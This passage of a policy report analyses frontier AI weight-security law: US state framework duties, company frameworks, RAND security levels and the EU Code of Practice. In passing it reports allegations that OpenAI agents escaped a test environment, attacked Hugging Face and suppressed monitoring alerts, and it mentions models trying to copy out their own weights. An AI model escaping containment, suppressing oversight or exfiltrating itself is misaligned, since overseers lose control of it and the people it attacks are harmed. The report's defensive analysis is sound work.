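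The duty therefore binds each developer to whatever it wrote. Suppose one company promises to review access to its weights every three months and another promises a yearly review. If both review access once a year, their security is equal, but only the first has broken the law.

This design can be easier to enforce than a duty of reasonable care. In *LabMD*, the appeals court rejected an order that gave a judge nothing specific to enforce. A framework can contain specific commitments, such as a security review in March, and if the company misses that review, no expert needs to testify about what a reasonable developer would have done. But the developer decides how specific its commitments are, and a promise of "appropriate" access controls would again require expert testimony.

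*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends the basic approach. It makes the usual case for open wording and adds that policymakers can learn from the practices companies design and the evidence they disclose. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) is more critical. It scores SB 53 against ten governance principles, finds only partial or vague alignment, and questions whether a law centred on disclosure is adequate for catastrophic risk. That doubt seems justified for weight security, because legislators may learn from disclosure what to require later, but those requirements would come too late for weights stolen in the meantime.

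New York could tighten its version without a new statute. The act sets up an office inside the Department of Financial Services, which issued the cybersecurity rule for banks. The office can adopt rules to implement the act and can consider further reporting and publication requirements, including requiring developers to send it their frameworks. It could plausibly define "in detail" to require developers to name the attackers they plan for. It probably could not prescribe the security controls themselves, because the act contains no security standard for such a rule to implement.

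### False statements, redactions and changes

Each act also bans "materially false or misleading" statements by frontier developers about catastrophic risk and how they manage it, and by large frontier developers about whether they follow their frameworks. If a large frontier developer's framework requires two people to approve every copy of the weights, but one engineer can make copies alone, the developer has broken its framework. If it then assures a customer that it follows the framework, it has probably committed a second violation.

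A statement is exempt if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption would probably cover an executive who relied on a careful internal report that turned out to be wrong. It doesn't cover breaking the framework, so a company that does so by honest mistake still commits a violation. The court can then consider the company's good faith only when it sets the penalty, which depends on how severe the violation was.

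Developers may redact their published frameworks where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of material they removed and explain why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years. Weight security is an obvious candidate for redaction, because a thief could use a precise account of who can copy the weights and from which machines.

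In principle, redaction lets a company make exact promises without helping attackers. The redacted passages are still part of the framework, so the company has to keep to them, and a state investigator can ask for them. Such requests are realistic, since California's attorney general served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI about cybersecurity incidents on 1 October 2026 (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). But a company that would rather not commit itself can leave the detail out of the framework, which is simpler than redacting it.

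The company can also change its promises. It must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a "material modification" it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. The acts don't forbid weakening the framework, and no official has to approve the change or accept the justification. A developer that expects to miss its own standard can therefore lower it beforehand, though it would still be liable for any breach before the change. The acts don't specify which version binds the company between the decision and publication, but the company is safer assuming the already published version does.

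The fines are small for companies of this size. For a developer that just meets the revenue test, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. New York's original bill would have allowed ten times as much. Fines could still add up, because none of the acts explains how to count violations. If a company promises to check its access logs weekly and doesn't do so for a year, that might be one violation or 52. In California the maximum would be $1 million for one violation and $52 million for 52. In New York 52 violations could cost $154 million.

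### What the companies have promised

Most large developers wrote frameworks before any state required them. The findings in SB 53 include this fact, and also that not all developers were giving the public consistent and sufficient information. The table shows this inconsistency in what six large developers promised about weight security in 2025. The promises come from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework, xAI's Risk Management Framework and Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework. SL2 to SL4 are RAND's security levels, each defined by the class of attacker it is likely to stop.

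| Developer and edition | Attackers named | What triggers stronger security | Security level cited | Excluded or left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Criminal groups, corporate spies, terrorists, ordinary insiders, untargeted state campaigns | Significant help to people with basic technical training in making weapons of mass destruction; ability to replace an entry-level AI researcher | Its own "ASL-3" | States that target Anthropic specifically; a few groups with state-level resources; insiders with access to systems that process weights |
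| OpenAI, April 2025 | None in particular; the company must work out its own threat models | "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | Its own "High" standard | The standard for "Critical" models, not yet written |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | None directly; the RAND levels imply them | Set capability levels in weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research | SL2 for most; SL3 for speeding up AI research; SL4 for automating it | The levels are recommendations, which the company presents as suited to the whole industry |
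| Meta, February 2025 | None | "High" or "Critical" risk in cybersecurity or in chemical and biological weapons | None | For "Critical" models, whatever is not technically feasible and commercially practicable |
| xAI, August 2025 | A motivated non-state actor | None stated | None | States, by implication |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Most cybercrime groups and insiders | "High" risk in weapons, cyberattacks or autonomy | None by number; the wording resembles SL3 | States, by implication; measures for "Critical" models, still to be developed |

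None of the six developers firmly promised to stop a capable state from stealing its weights. Google DeepMind comes closest, but it only recommends SL4, and only for models that could automate AI research. RAND doubted in 2024 that any company could yet keep out the most capable states, so not promising to do so is at least honest. But it also means that a company might lose its weights to a foreign intelligence service, the theft many people worry about most, without breaking its own framework.

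The companies also make different kinds of promise. xAI promises an outcome, that a motivated non-state actor will not be able to steal critical information about its models. OpenAI mostly promises practices, such as restricting access, building defences in layers and commissioning independent audits. If a criminal gang stole both companies' weights, xAI would struggle to show that it had kept its promise, while OpenAI might be able to show that it had followed every practice on its list. But OpenAI's promise is easier to check before a theft, because an inspector can confirm that an audit took place but can't easily tell whether xAI's security would stop an attack that hasn't happened.

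Until 14 May 2025, Anthropic's policy counted employees among the attackers that its ASL-3 standard had to protect against. That day the company narrowed the standard to exclude "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have, or can request, access to systems that process the model weights. Eight days later it announced that it was applying ASL-3 for the first time, to its new model Claude Opus 4. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, objected that Anthropic had weakened the standard just before it had to meet it.

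The objection has force, because people who can already reach the weights are the insiders best placed to steal them. In Anthropic's defence, stopping a determined engineer who works with the weights every day is among the hardest problems in security, and falsely claiming to do so would have been worse than admitting the gap. Greenblatt could spot the change because the policy was specific enough for him to compare two versions, which a promise of "appropriate" safeguards would not have allowed.

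SB 53 would have allowed the change. Anthropic would have had to publish the new text and a justification by mid-June 2025, three weeks after it began using ASL-3. SB 53's phrase "internal or external parties" would not have prohibited the change, because a company still describes its approach if it describes its protection against some insiders and discloses that it has none against others.

Anthropic went much further in its next major rewrite, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The new policy relies on published roadmaps and risk reports, and separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards fell short. A pause now depends partly on whether the company has a significant lead over its competitors.

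The legal effect of that rewrite is uncertain, because Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and treats the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. If only the compliance document counts as "its own frontier AI framework", Anthropic can rewrite the voluntary policy without changing its legal duties under the act. California could argue that the definition, "documented technical and organizational protocols", fits both documents. Either way, the act bans misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so a false claim in the voluntary policy could still violate it. The compliance document is the better starting point for finding out what Anthropic must do about its weights, rather than what it intends to do.

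### Whether the duty punishes candour

Because the acts penalise broken promises, a company's lawyers may advise it to promise less and to use vague terms, which are harder to breach than precise ones. If companies respond this way, the acts will produce less of the information about security that they were meant to produce.

Lawyers who advise companies to publish fewer security promises are right up to a point. Suppose a framework contains 40 promises that an outsider could check, and the company has a 2% chance of breaking each one in a given year. The chance of breaking at least one is 1 − 0.98^40, or about 55%. With only five such promises, it is about 10%. A company that wants to be confident it will never break the law therefore has good reason to delete 35 promises, including some that describe excellent practices.

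The expected fines are small for companies this large, though. If a company makes forty promises and each has a 2% chance of being broken in a given year, it will break 0.8 a year on average. In California, the expected fines would be at most $800,000 a year, assuming each slip counted as one violation and the attorney general caught every one. With five promises, the figure would be $100,000. No company with revenue above $500 million will redesign its security policy to save $700,000 a year. If the duty does discourage candour, it is because companies fear an official finding that they broke a safety law, and the lawsuits and headlines that would follow.

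An early dispute shows how vague wording helps developers. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI was treating the model as "High" in cybersecurity, and its framework appeared to require safeguards at that level against a model acting contrary to its developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Any developer whose security promises can be read two ways could use the same defence, although this dispute was not about model weights.

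California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face, is more troubling for anyone who wants companies to be open. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI had assured the public that it ran its tests under strict control and constant oversight, yet missed or ignored signs that its agents had got out. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state also cites OpenAI's own disclosures, including one that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* adds that the attorney general pointed to the company's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade.

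Silence would have done little to protect OpenAI, although a cautious general counsel could conclude that the company should have kept quiet. OpenAI's spokesperson told reporters that the suit singles the company out for a problem that every major lab has identified, and pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports it has published since July. The complaint nevertheless accuses OpenAI of a "lack of transparency". The attack would have become public anyway, because the victim knew about it. When weights are stolen, by contrast, the developer may be the only one who knows.

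The title page of the complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, not SB 53. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) likewise describes the case as one about unfair or fraudulent business practices and a danger to public safety. No court has yet tested these allegations, and they concern agents that escaped from a test environment rather than stolen weights. But the theory that a company told the public one thing about its security and did another would apply equally well to a broken promise about weights.

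Under the older law, breaking a published promise can also have consequences beyond a $1 million fine. The state wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the disputed practices. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, but private plaintiffs who have lost money or property can sue under the Unfair Competition Law, and California courts let them base such claims on violations of other statutes. Four non-profit organisations used that law to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX four days before the state sued (Platkin LLP, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026).

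Some pressures push companies towards precision instead. Outside experts can compare frameworks and embarrass companies with vague ones, and business customers can ask why a supplier won't name the attackers it plans for. A company that advertises strong security but commits to little in its framework also risks being accused of misleading marketing. These pressures led companies to publish the first frameworks before any law required it, but their effect is uneven. In 2025, Meta's and xAI's promises were much shorter than some other companies', with no obvious harm to either company. Competition can also lower standards, as Anthropic's rewrite of its pause pledge suggests.

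Being precise about a promise's limits sometimes reduces legal risk. Anthropic stated that ASL-3 does not cover states that target the company, so a theft by such a state would not by itself break the promise. Meta promised protections against "hacking or exfiltration" without naming any attacker, so it could face an argument that it meant all of them. The candour problem is therefore worst for specific promises about routine practices, such as monthly reviews and two-person approvals, which are also the promises an inspector could most easily check.

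How much this duty matters depends on whether anyone finds out when a company breaks it. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group campaigns for stronger regulation, but the text of the act supports its claim. Of the three states, only Illinois requires yearly independent audits, and its auditors will be able to read the unredacted framework. Audits would make it riskier to break specific promises, which would give companies a reason to keep their promises vague unless the law also required them to be specific.

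New York's original act required a developer's protocol to state its compliance requirements specifically enough for others to tell readily whether the developer had followed them, as Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* explains. The legislature dropped this requirement when it adopted California's model, whose "in detail" standard is weaker. Restoring it would make vagueness much less advantageous, since every large developer would have to specify which attackers it plans for, which capabilities trigger stronger protection, which practices it follows and how often. Most of these details would be of little use to a thief, and a company could redact the rest. Ziosi lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make in carrying out SB 53, and New York's new office can address the same question as soon as the state's act takes effect in January 2027.

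## Security levels defined by the attacker they withstand

xAI's promise to keep out "a motivated non-state actor" could refer to a lone hobbyist or to a criminal group with a million dollars to spend. Google DeepMind's framework is easier to interpret because it cites numbered security levels with published definitions. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, the RAND report that introduced those levels, sorted attackers into five classes and worked out what protection would probably stop each one. They relied mainly on interviews with 32 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies, government specialists in national security and two people who study insider threats.

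### Five classes of attacker

RAND calls the classes operational capacities and numbers them OC1 to OC5. Each sets a rough upper limit on the people, time, money and existing access behind a single operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used the same classes in later work on algorithmic insights, and the EU Code uses RAND's definition of one of them. The table's last column comes from counting the scores experts gave to 38 ways of accessing model weights.

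| Class | Typical attackers | People | Time and budget | What they start with | Attacks (of 38) with a better than 60% chance against an ordinary technology company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists; hackers who attack at random | One person with some professional knowledge | Several days, $1,000 | Nothing | 0 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers; skilled groups on low-priority jobs | One broadly capable person | Several weeks, $10,000 | Their own hacking tools and servers | 2 |
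| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months, $1 million | Major attack infrastructure or, for an insider, access to sensitive systems | 13 |
| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies | 100 people with experience in hacking, spying and physical operations | A year, $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications | 18 |
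| OC5 | The few operations that the most capable states care about most | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years, $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | 29 |

An operation's resources define its class, and the typical attackers listed are only examples. The same intelligence agency can therefore run operations in different classes. According to RAND, the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of operations receive OC5-level resources. Whether a developer faces an OC4 or OC5 operation depends mostly on how badly a state wants its weights.

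OC3 includes attackers as different as a disgruntled researcher and a ransomware gang. RAND grouped them because defending against either costs about the same, although the defences only partly overlap.

### Which attacks each class can carry out

The 38 attacks fall into nine categories. Four involve ordinary hacking: running malicious code, stealing login details, breaking the access control system, and bypassing it. The other five are attacks specific to AI software; eavesdropping and reaching isolated networks; physical entry; attacks through suppliers; and recruiting or coercing people. Some attacks are cheap. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device, and RAND found that even many security experts didn't know this.

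RAND included an attack if it found evidence of successful use, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that were still secret. The experts then scored each attack for each class from 1 (up to a 20% chance of success) to 5 (more than 80%). Nevo and colleagues give bribing an employee a 1 for OC1 and OC2, a 4 for OC3 and OC4, and a 5 for OC5.

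Each score rates how likely a single attempt at an attack is to succeed. An attack counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, so the scores are not the odds of stealing them. A real theft would usually combine several attacks. A class of attacker that tries often will also succeed more often.

Nine of the attacks score 1 for every class up to OC3 but higher for at least one of the two state classes, although the count in the report's text is eight. Six of the nine involve physical force, physical access or people, such as getting past a building's locks and guards or placing an agent in a job at the company. A seventh is picking up the signals that electronic equipment gives off.

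RAND used the scores to help assign each defence to a security level. A defence goes into the lowest level whose attackers have more than a 20% chance of carrying out the attack it guards against. Bribery scores 1 for OC2 and 4 for OC3, so defences against it begin at the third level. RAND then adjusted the lists over several rounds with the experts.

### From SL1 to SL5

RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each class of attacker. For each level, it also describes a benchmark, a list of measures it considers roughly the minimum. Each benchmark includes all the measures from the levels below it.

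A company reaches SL1 by using modern cloud services sensibly. This level includes multi-factor authentication, regular software updates, restricted access to sensitive files and a record of who opened them. RAND considers these measures enough to stop only the most trivial attackers.

At SL2 the company applies standard security practices everywhere. The weights are stored only on servers, staff track every copy, and outside testers look for holes. The aim is to leave no gaps, because attackers look for the one neglected machine. The breach of LastPass, a password manager, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, and the software's maker had published a fix more than two years earlier. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a company at this level.

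SL3 reduces the number of ways to reach the weights. Fewer people have access, and those who do must work through an interface that makes the weights hard to copy. Particularly sensitive actions need approval from more than one person. The company also runs a programme to detect disloyal insiders, and it pays an elite outside team with access to its designs and code to attack its systems. Two independent layers of security must protect the weights, so that one failure doesn't expose them.

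Most of the steps that RAND called urgent in 2024 belong to SL2 and SL3. They include keeping the weights in a few monitored places, giving fewer people access, hardening the interfaces and setting up insider threat programmes. RAND thought a company that prioritised these steps could finish most of them in about a year, and said that frontier developers had not yet fully implemented them.

Moving to SL4 is harder because the company can no longer trust software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. Physical devices that a hacker can't reprogram remotely limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. The company uses confidential computing, in which a chip keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected area that other software on the machine cannot read. Nobody may bring unauthorised devices near the equipment. The security team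 needs experience with intelligence agencies and the ability to find unknown software flaws itself. The company also vets its investors. FedRAMP High, the main cybersecurity condition in the AI Diffusion Rule, is only one item on the SL4 list.

At SL5, the weights stay on a network with no connection to the outside world, except when the model is serving customers. Nobody works near the hardware unsupervised. Software and hardware come from inside the company or from extremely reliable suppliers. Eight independent layers of security protect the weights, up from four at SL4. The protection must match what the US government requires for its most sensitive intelligence.

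The exception for customers is a serious gap, because a model that answers questions over the internet needs some connection to it. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet protect such a model against the most capable attackers. It recommended developing a device that would hold the weights and answer queries but never release the weights, much as existing security hardware does with encryption keys. RAND said SL5 was not yet possible, gave five years as an example of how long the missing measures might take, and expected companies to need help from the national security community.

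### A bribe and an unknown flaw

Suppose a criminal group offers an engineer $500,000, an amount within an OC3 budget, to copy a model's weights. At SL1, the engineer may already have the weights on a laptop and can take them home. At SL2, the engineer has to copy them from a server, which leaves a record that may help the police later but doesn't prevent the theft.

At SL3, the engineer can use the model but can't easily open the weights file, and exporting it would need a colleague's approval, so the group has to bribe both of them or find a flaw in the interface. At SL4, two corrupt engineers would still have to get terabytes of data through a connection that the hardware keeps slow, and they couldn't have their own phones or drives in the room. At SL5, someone else is always watching, and strict rules on moving data stop authorised staff from carrying large amounts out.

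An attacker can also use a zero-day, a software flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about. Attackers used such flaws to put spyware on the iPhones of employees at the security company Kaspersky. Installing updates promptly, the main defence at SL1 and SL2, doesn't help because no update yet fixes the flaw. At SL3 the developer assumes that attackers have a zero-day and tries to ensure that it isn't enough to steal the weights. The developer limits the amount of code that can access the weights and adds a second layer of defence.

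Extra layers help a lot if they fail independently. In a hypothetical case where an attacker has a 30% chance of getting through any one layer, the chance of getting through two is 9%, through four 0.8%, and through eight less than 0.01%. But if a single administrator can switch off all eight, and a state has a 5% chance of recruiting that administrator, the overall risk is at least 5% however many layers there are. This is why so much of the effort at SL4 and SL5 goes into staff and suppliers as well as software.

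### How far to trust the levels

All of this rests on expert judgement. RAND did not measure how often attackers break into companies at each level, and it couldn't have done so for SL5, which no company had reached. Some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, so the scores are not true averages. RAND describes them as a conceptual "center of mass" of the experts' opinions.

The scores also describe attacks on an ordinary company with SL1 security. They support the claim that a criminal gang can bribe its way into such a company, but they don't measure how often the same gang would fail at SL3. The evidence for that is the judgment of experienced people who looked at the list of measures and thought it was about right.

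The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, and their arguments about SL3 were mostly over details. They disagreed more about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, but others called this restriction unnecessary or unworkable. Some considered limits on how fast data can leave extremely useful, while others considered them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. Confidential computing had overwhelming support, though RAND noted in mid-2024 that the technology was not yet ready for routine use.

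If the experts were wrong, they probably underestimated state attackers. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Estimates of an attack's cost can also mislead. A flaw in the Chrome browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop, but a state that already has one can reuse it for very little.

Another weakness in the definitions is that an SL4 system "can likely thwart most" OC4 operations, but an OC4 attacker can try again. If such a system stopped 95% of attempts and states made 20 independent attempts in a year, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 64%. Real attempts aren't independent, because a defender learns from the ones it notices, but a system that stops most attempts could still have a substantial chance of being breached.

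A company that claims to be at SL3 is giving its own uncertified opinion about which attackers it could probably withstand. RAND says that the benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, though in separate work it sketched an industry consortium that would certify companies. The levels are most useful for finding gaps. Even people who disagree about SL5 can see that a company with no insider threat programme and many scattered copies of its weights is clearly not at SL3.

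### The SL5 standard of 2026

RAND's SL5 was a list of measures, several of which did not exist yet. In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft of a standard that engineers could build from. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded a year earlier, which consulted about 100 specialists from AI companies, government and data centres. The acknowledgements include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, though being listed doesn't mean they endorse the whole draft.

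The goal is for AI companies to be *able* to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore starts with the measures that take longest. A company can't add shielding to a finished data centre at short notice, and chip makers need years to design new security features, so customers have to request them early. Vetting staff and building an insider threat team also take time. Version 0.1 leaves out many ordinary controls that SL5 would need, because a company can add those later.

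The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US catalogue of security controls that FedRAMP also draws on. It keeps NIST's text and adds instructions in ten families of controls, from access control to supply chains. For example, one NIST control requires two authorised people to approve certain actions, which each organisation chooses. The draft tells companies to focus on operations involving the protected models or their encryption keys, and requires one of the two people to come from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff.

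The weights would sit in "Weight Enclaves", small isolated zones inside a larger network that has no link to the internet. Only tested and digitally signed code could run there. A physical limit on outgoing data would protect the weights even if every other measure failed. Researchers, and AI models running experiments, would mostly work in the larger network, where they could test code more freely. The buildings would follow the US rules for rooms where officials handle secret intelligence, with no wireless devices, windows only where safety codes require them, and double doors that prevent anyone from slipping in behind a colleague.

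Thiergart and colleagues intend this design for a company that is close to fully automating its AI research and for which using a model internally is worth more than selling access to it. A network with no outside connection can't serve customers, so the draft does not solve the problem RAND left open of how to protect a model while the public uses it.

The draft also says it is unclear whether a private company can vet staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can secure long-distance links between sites against a state. It says that current methods for spotting malicious training data would not stop a sophisticated attacker. Commercial chips also fall short. The memory protection in Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depends partly on a separate processor, and chip makers' security claims exclude physical attacks. The draft counts a model that tries to copy itself out as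 a kind of insider, but it has no measures aimed specifically at that yet.

### Where developers stand

Two public estimates from 2025 put the leading companies around SL2. In *Security*, a talk given in May, Thiergart (2025) guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought a few might have begun on parts of SL4 and some were much further behind. In July, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) said that no company met SL3.

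The two are compatible, because a company can adopt some SL4 measures and still lack an essential part of SL3. RAND warned that strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another. A developer with excellent network security would not meet SL3 if hundreds of people could copy the weights, however much it had spent on security.

Neither estimate is strong evidence. Thiergart said that her estimate was her own and that companies don't publish this information. She also leads the effort to get them to SL5, which gives her unusually good access to their security teams but also a reason to stress how far they are from it. Both estimates are now more than a year old, long enough for a willing company to have carried out most of RAND's urgent list.

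For the top of the scale, Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* argues that no existing facility or security plan could both make full use of a frontier AI system and defend it against a top-priority state operation. If US national security depended on protecting these systems tomorrow, he writes, the country would still be years from being able to do it. Nevo led the RAND study, so his paper is not an independent check on it.

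### When AI helps the attacker

RAND's attacker classes specify numbers of human experts, and AI can now do some of those experts' work. Thiergart mentioned in her talk that in May 2025 someone used OpenAI's o3 model to find a zero-day vulnerability in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers. By July 2026, OpenAI's models were able to break into Hugging Face without a person directing them. A small gang with such tools may be able to do what once took an intelligence agency, and a company that chose SL3 to keep out gangs would then have chosen too low a level.

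AI tools would have to make each criminal roughly 30 times as productive for a gang of ten working for four months to match the labour of an OC4 operation. The gang puts in 40 person-months, while 100 people working for a year put in 1,200. These tools would not give the gang legal cover, intercepted phone calls or a trained agent to place inside the company, and the gang would still struggle to get past guards. So AI probably strengthens hacking attacks long before physical ones. A developer worried about well-equipped criminals might need SL4's limits on software and data transfer sooner than its extra guards.

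The definitions of the levels still hold when this happens. Resources and ability define each class, so a gang that can do the work of 100 experts has, for most purposes, moved up to OC4, which SL3 was never meant to stop. The lists of measures, however, go out of date. RAND scored the attacks as they stood in 2024 and marked seven of them, including social engineering (tricking people into giving access) and password cracking, as likely to change very quickly. A company that adopted every SL3 measure on the 2024 list may no longer be protected against the attackers that SL3 is meant to stop. A law that required those measures would therefore need a regulator to keep them up to date, as New York's financial regulator has done with its cybersecurity rule.

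Defenders can also use AI, and frontier developers have their own best models before anyone else does, so they can search their systems for flaws before criminals get a comparable tool. Nevo still expects attackers to benefit first, because a defender has to test a new tool, get it approved and roll it out across critical systems, while an attacker can just try it. That seems right for most companies, but less obviously so for an AI developer that makes its own security the first use of each new model.

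### Whether any level stops a determined state

Sceptics can point to a long record of states stealing things that other states badly wanted to protect. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* gives the example of a fighter aircraft. China stole many of the designs by breaking into less secure companies on the project and using them to reach others. RAND adds that intruders have got into several US intelligence agencies. An AI company with a few years of practice is unlikely to protect its secrets better than those agencies did.

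RAND is more cautious about its highest security level than about the lower ones. It says the lower levels "can likely" stop their attackers, but describes SL5 as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations. Its list of 38 attacks includes a military takeover of the site, which no company's security team will prevent.

Still, the fighter's design is harder to protect than a set of weights in one way, because thousands of engineers at many companies need the drawings to build the aircraft, whereas few people need to read a weights file. But weights are harder to protect in another way, because a commercial developer has to run the model on them to answer questions from millions of strangers.

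A security level can be worth reaching even if some attackers can defeat it. Even the most capable states can mount only a few OC5 operations at a time, whereas they can run a hundred or more OC4 operations each year. If stealing a model requires an OC5 operation, they will steal fewer models and have to give up other targets to do it. Thiergart similarly argues that strong security would at least make attacks far more expensive. Most attackers also aren't top-priority state teams, so a developer that gave up on security because the best spies might beat it would leave its weights exposed to criminals and its own disgruntled staff.

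The objection is still a reason not to promise too much. A developer can honestly say that it has made theft by a state slow, costly and likely to be noticed, but not that it has made such theft impossible.

### What SL5 would cost in research speed

Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars, and he wants the US government to own them and run them with private companies, as it does with its national laboratories. Some SL4 and SL5 measures would also slow people down, make it harder to work together or change a company's culture, and RAND's experts disagreed most about these measures.

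Thiergart, who wants companies to be ready for SL5, thinks several standard government methods would not work for them. US security clearances take too long. A very high proportion of AI companies' technical staff are not US citizens, and many would be hard to replace. Dividing information as strictly as government programmes do would reduce productivity too much, and few top engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert. Her draft standard therefore includes its own system for vetting staff and lets researchers work from remote offices that meet the same physical security rules.

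The draft's rules would still make it harder to train one model across several sites, which developers increasingly want to do. The sites must exchange updates constantly, and for a model with a trillion parameters, one full update at two bytes per parameter is 2 terabytes. If an enclave could send out only 10 megabits per second, that update would take about 18 days. The draft suggests carrying encrypted drives between sites once a day, but says that training across several sites may be impossible under its rules.

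Nevo proposes building the tools now and deciding later whether to use them. He calls this "optionality" and says that it does not in itself slow AI progress. That is true of research into better chips or a pilot data centre. It is less true of switching to SL5, because researchers would have to give up their usual ways of working while less careful rivals carried on as before. Nevo says that competition discourages companies from spending heavily on security unilaterally.

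A company must also decide when to switch to SL5. The SL5 Task Force aims for full protection six months after the decision. A company that waits until its model can automate AI research would spend those six months holding extremely valuable weights behind weaker defences. To avoid that, it would have to accept the slowdown before it was sure the model justified it, and when its researchers were most eager to press ahead. Nobody has yet run a frontier AI company at SL5, so both sides are guessing how much slower it would be.

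## How the EU Code of Practice gives content to adequate security

RAND's security levels are advice, and no law in force requires a developer to reach one of them, though the EU has come closest. Article 55 of its AI Act requires only "adequate" cybersecurity, but the EU Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, describes how a developer can provide it. The Code's chapter on safety and security, which applies only to models with systemic risk, covers security in Commitment 6 and lists the controls in Appendix 4. The *Safety & Security Chapter* page from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, reproduces the chapter in full.

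### From a Security Goal to a Model Report

Commitment 6 repeats the wording of Article 55 and adds that security must keep the systemic risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release "acceptable". The developer decides what is acceptable, using criteria based mainly on what its models can do. It must write these criteria down beforehand. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that this makes them harder to relax just before a launch.

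The developer first writes a Security Goal, which specifies the attackers its security is meant to stop. The goal must cover non-state outside attackers, insiders, and "other expected threat actors". It must also account for the current and expected capabilities of the developer's models, since a more dangerous model attracts more capable thieves.

Next, the developer implements the measures it needs to meet the goal. Appendix 4 lists controls under the objectives they serve. For example, a registry of storage locations helps account for every copy of the weights. A developer can replace a listed control with another that achieves the same objective. The list is only a minimum, because the glossary defines "including" as introducing the least that a term requires. A developer that had every listed control but could still easily lose its weights to a criminal gang would therefore not have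 met its goal.

The measures can come in stages as a model becomes more capable, so a half-trained model doesn't need all the protection that the finished one will. The developer must plan these stages in its Framework, the document that describes how it manages risk. The Framework has to outline the security that each tier of risk would require and estimate when the developer will have a model above the highest tier it has reached so far. Readers can compare the two entries to see whether the security is likely to be late, as it would be if the model were nine months away and the necessary hardware took a year to install.

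The developer then explains its security to the AI Office in a Model Report, due by the time it puts the model on the EU market. Under Measure 7.3, the report must state the Security Goal, describe every security measure, explain how the measures meet the goal and justify any replacement for a listed control. It must also compare the model's risks when its safeguards are working with its risks when testers draw out its full capabilities, which are roughly what a thief would get.

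The AI Office receives the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. A developer acting in good faith may send the report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim report first. The interim report doesn't have to describe security, so a model could be on sale for three weeks before the AI Office learned which attackers its developer had planned for. A developer that used the model internally for months before launch would have to protect it throughout, but would describe that protection only once it launched the model.

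The duty continues until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them, which means it covers old models that are no longer on sale. It also covers internal versions without safety training, which are at least as useful to a criminal as the public version. (A model weaker than one that anyone can already download is exempt.)

The public learns much less than the AI Office does. Developers publish summaries only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove details that would weaken security. CSET regrets these limits because they reduce outside scrutiny. By contrast, California's framework duty requires publication but sets no minimum standard.

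### RAND's attacker under another name

The glossary defines "non-state external threats" in terms that closely follow RAND's third class of attacker, OC3, although Commitment 6 and Appendix 4 contain no numbered security level.

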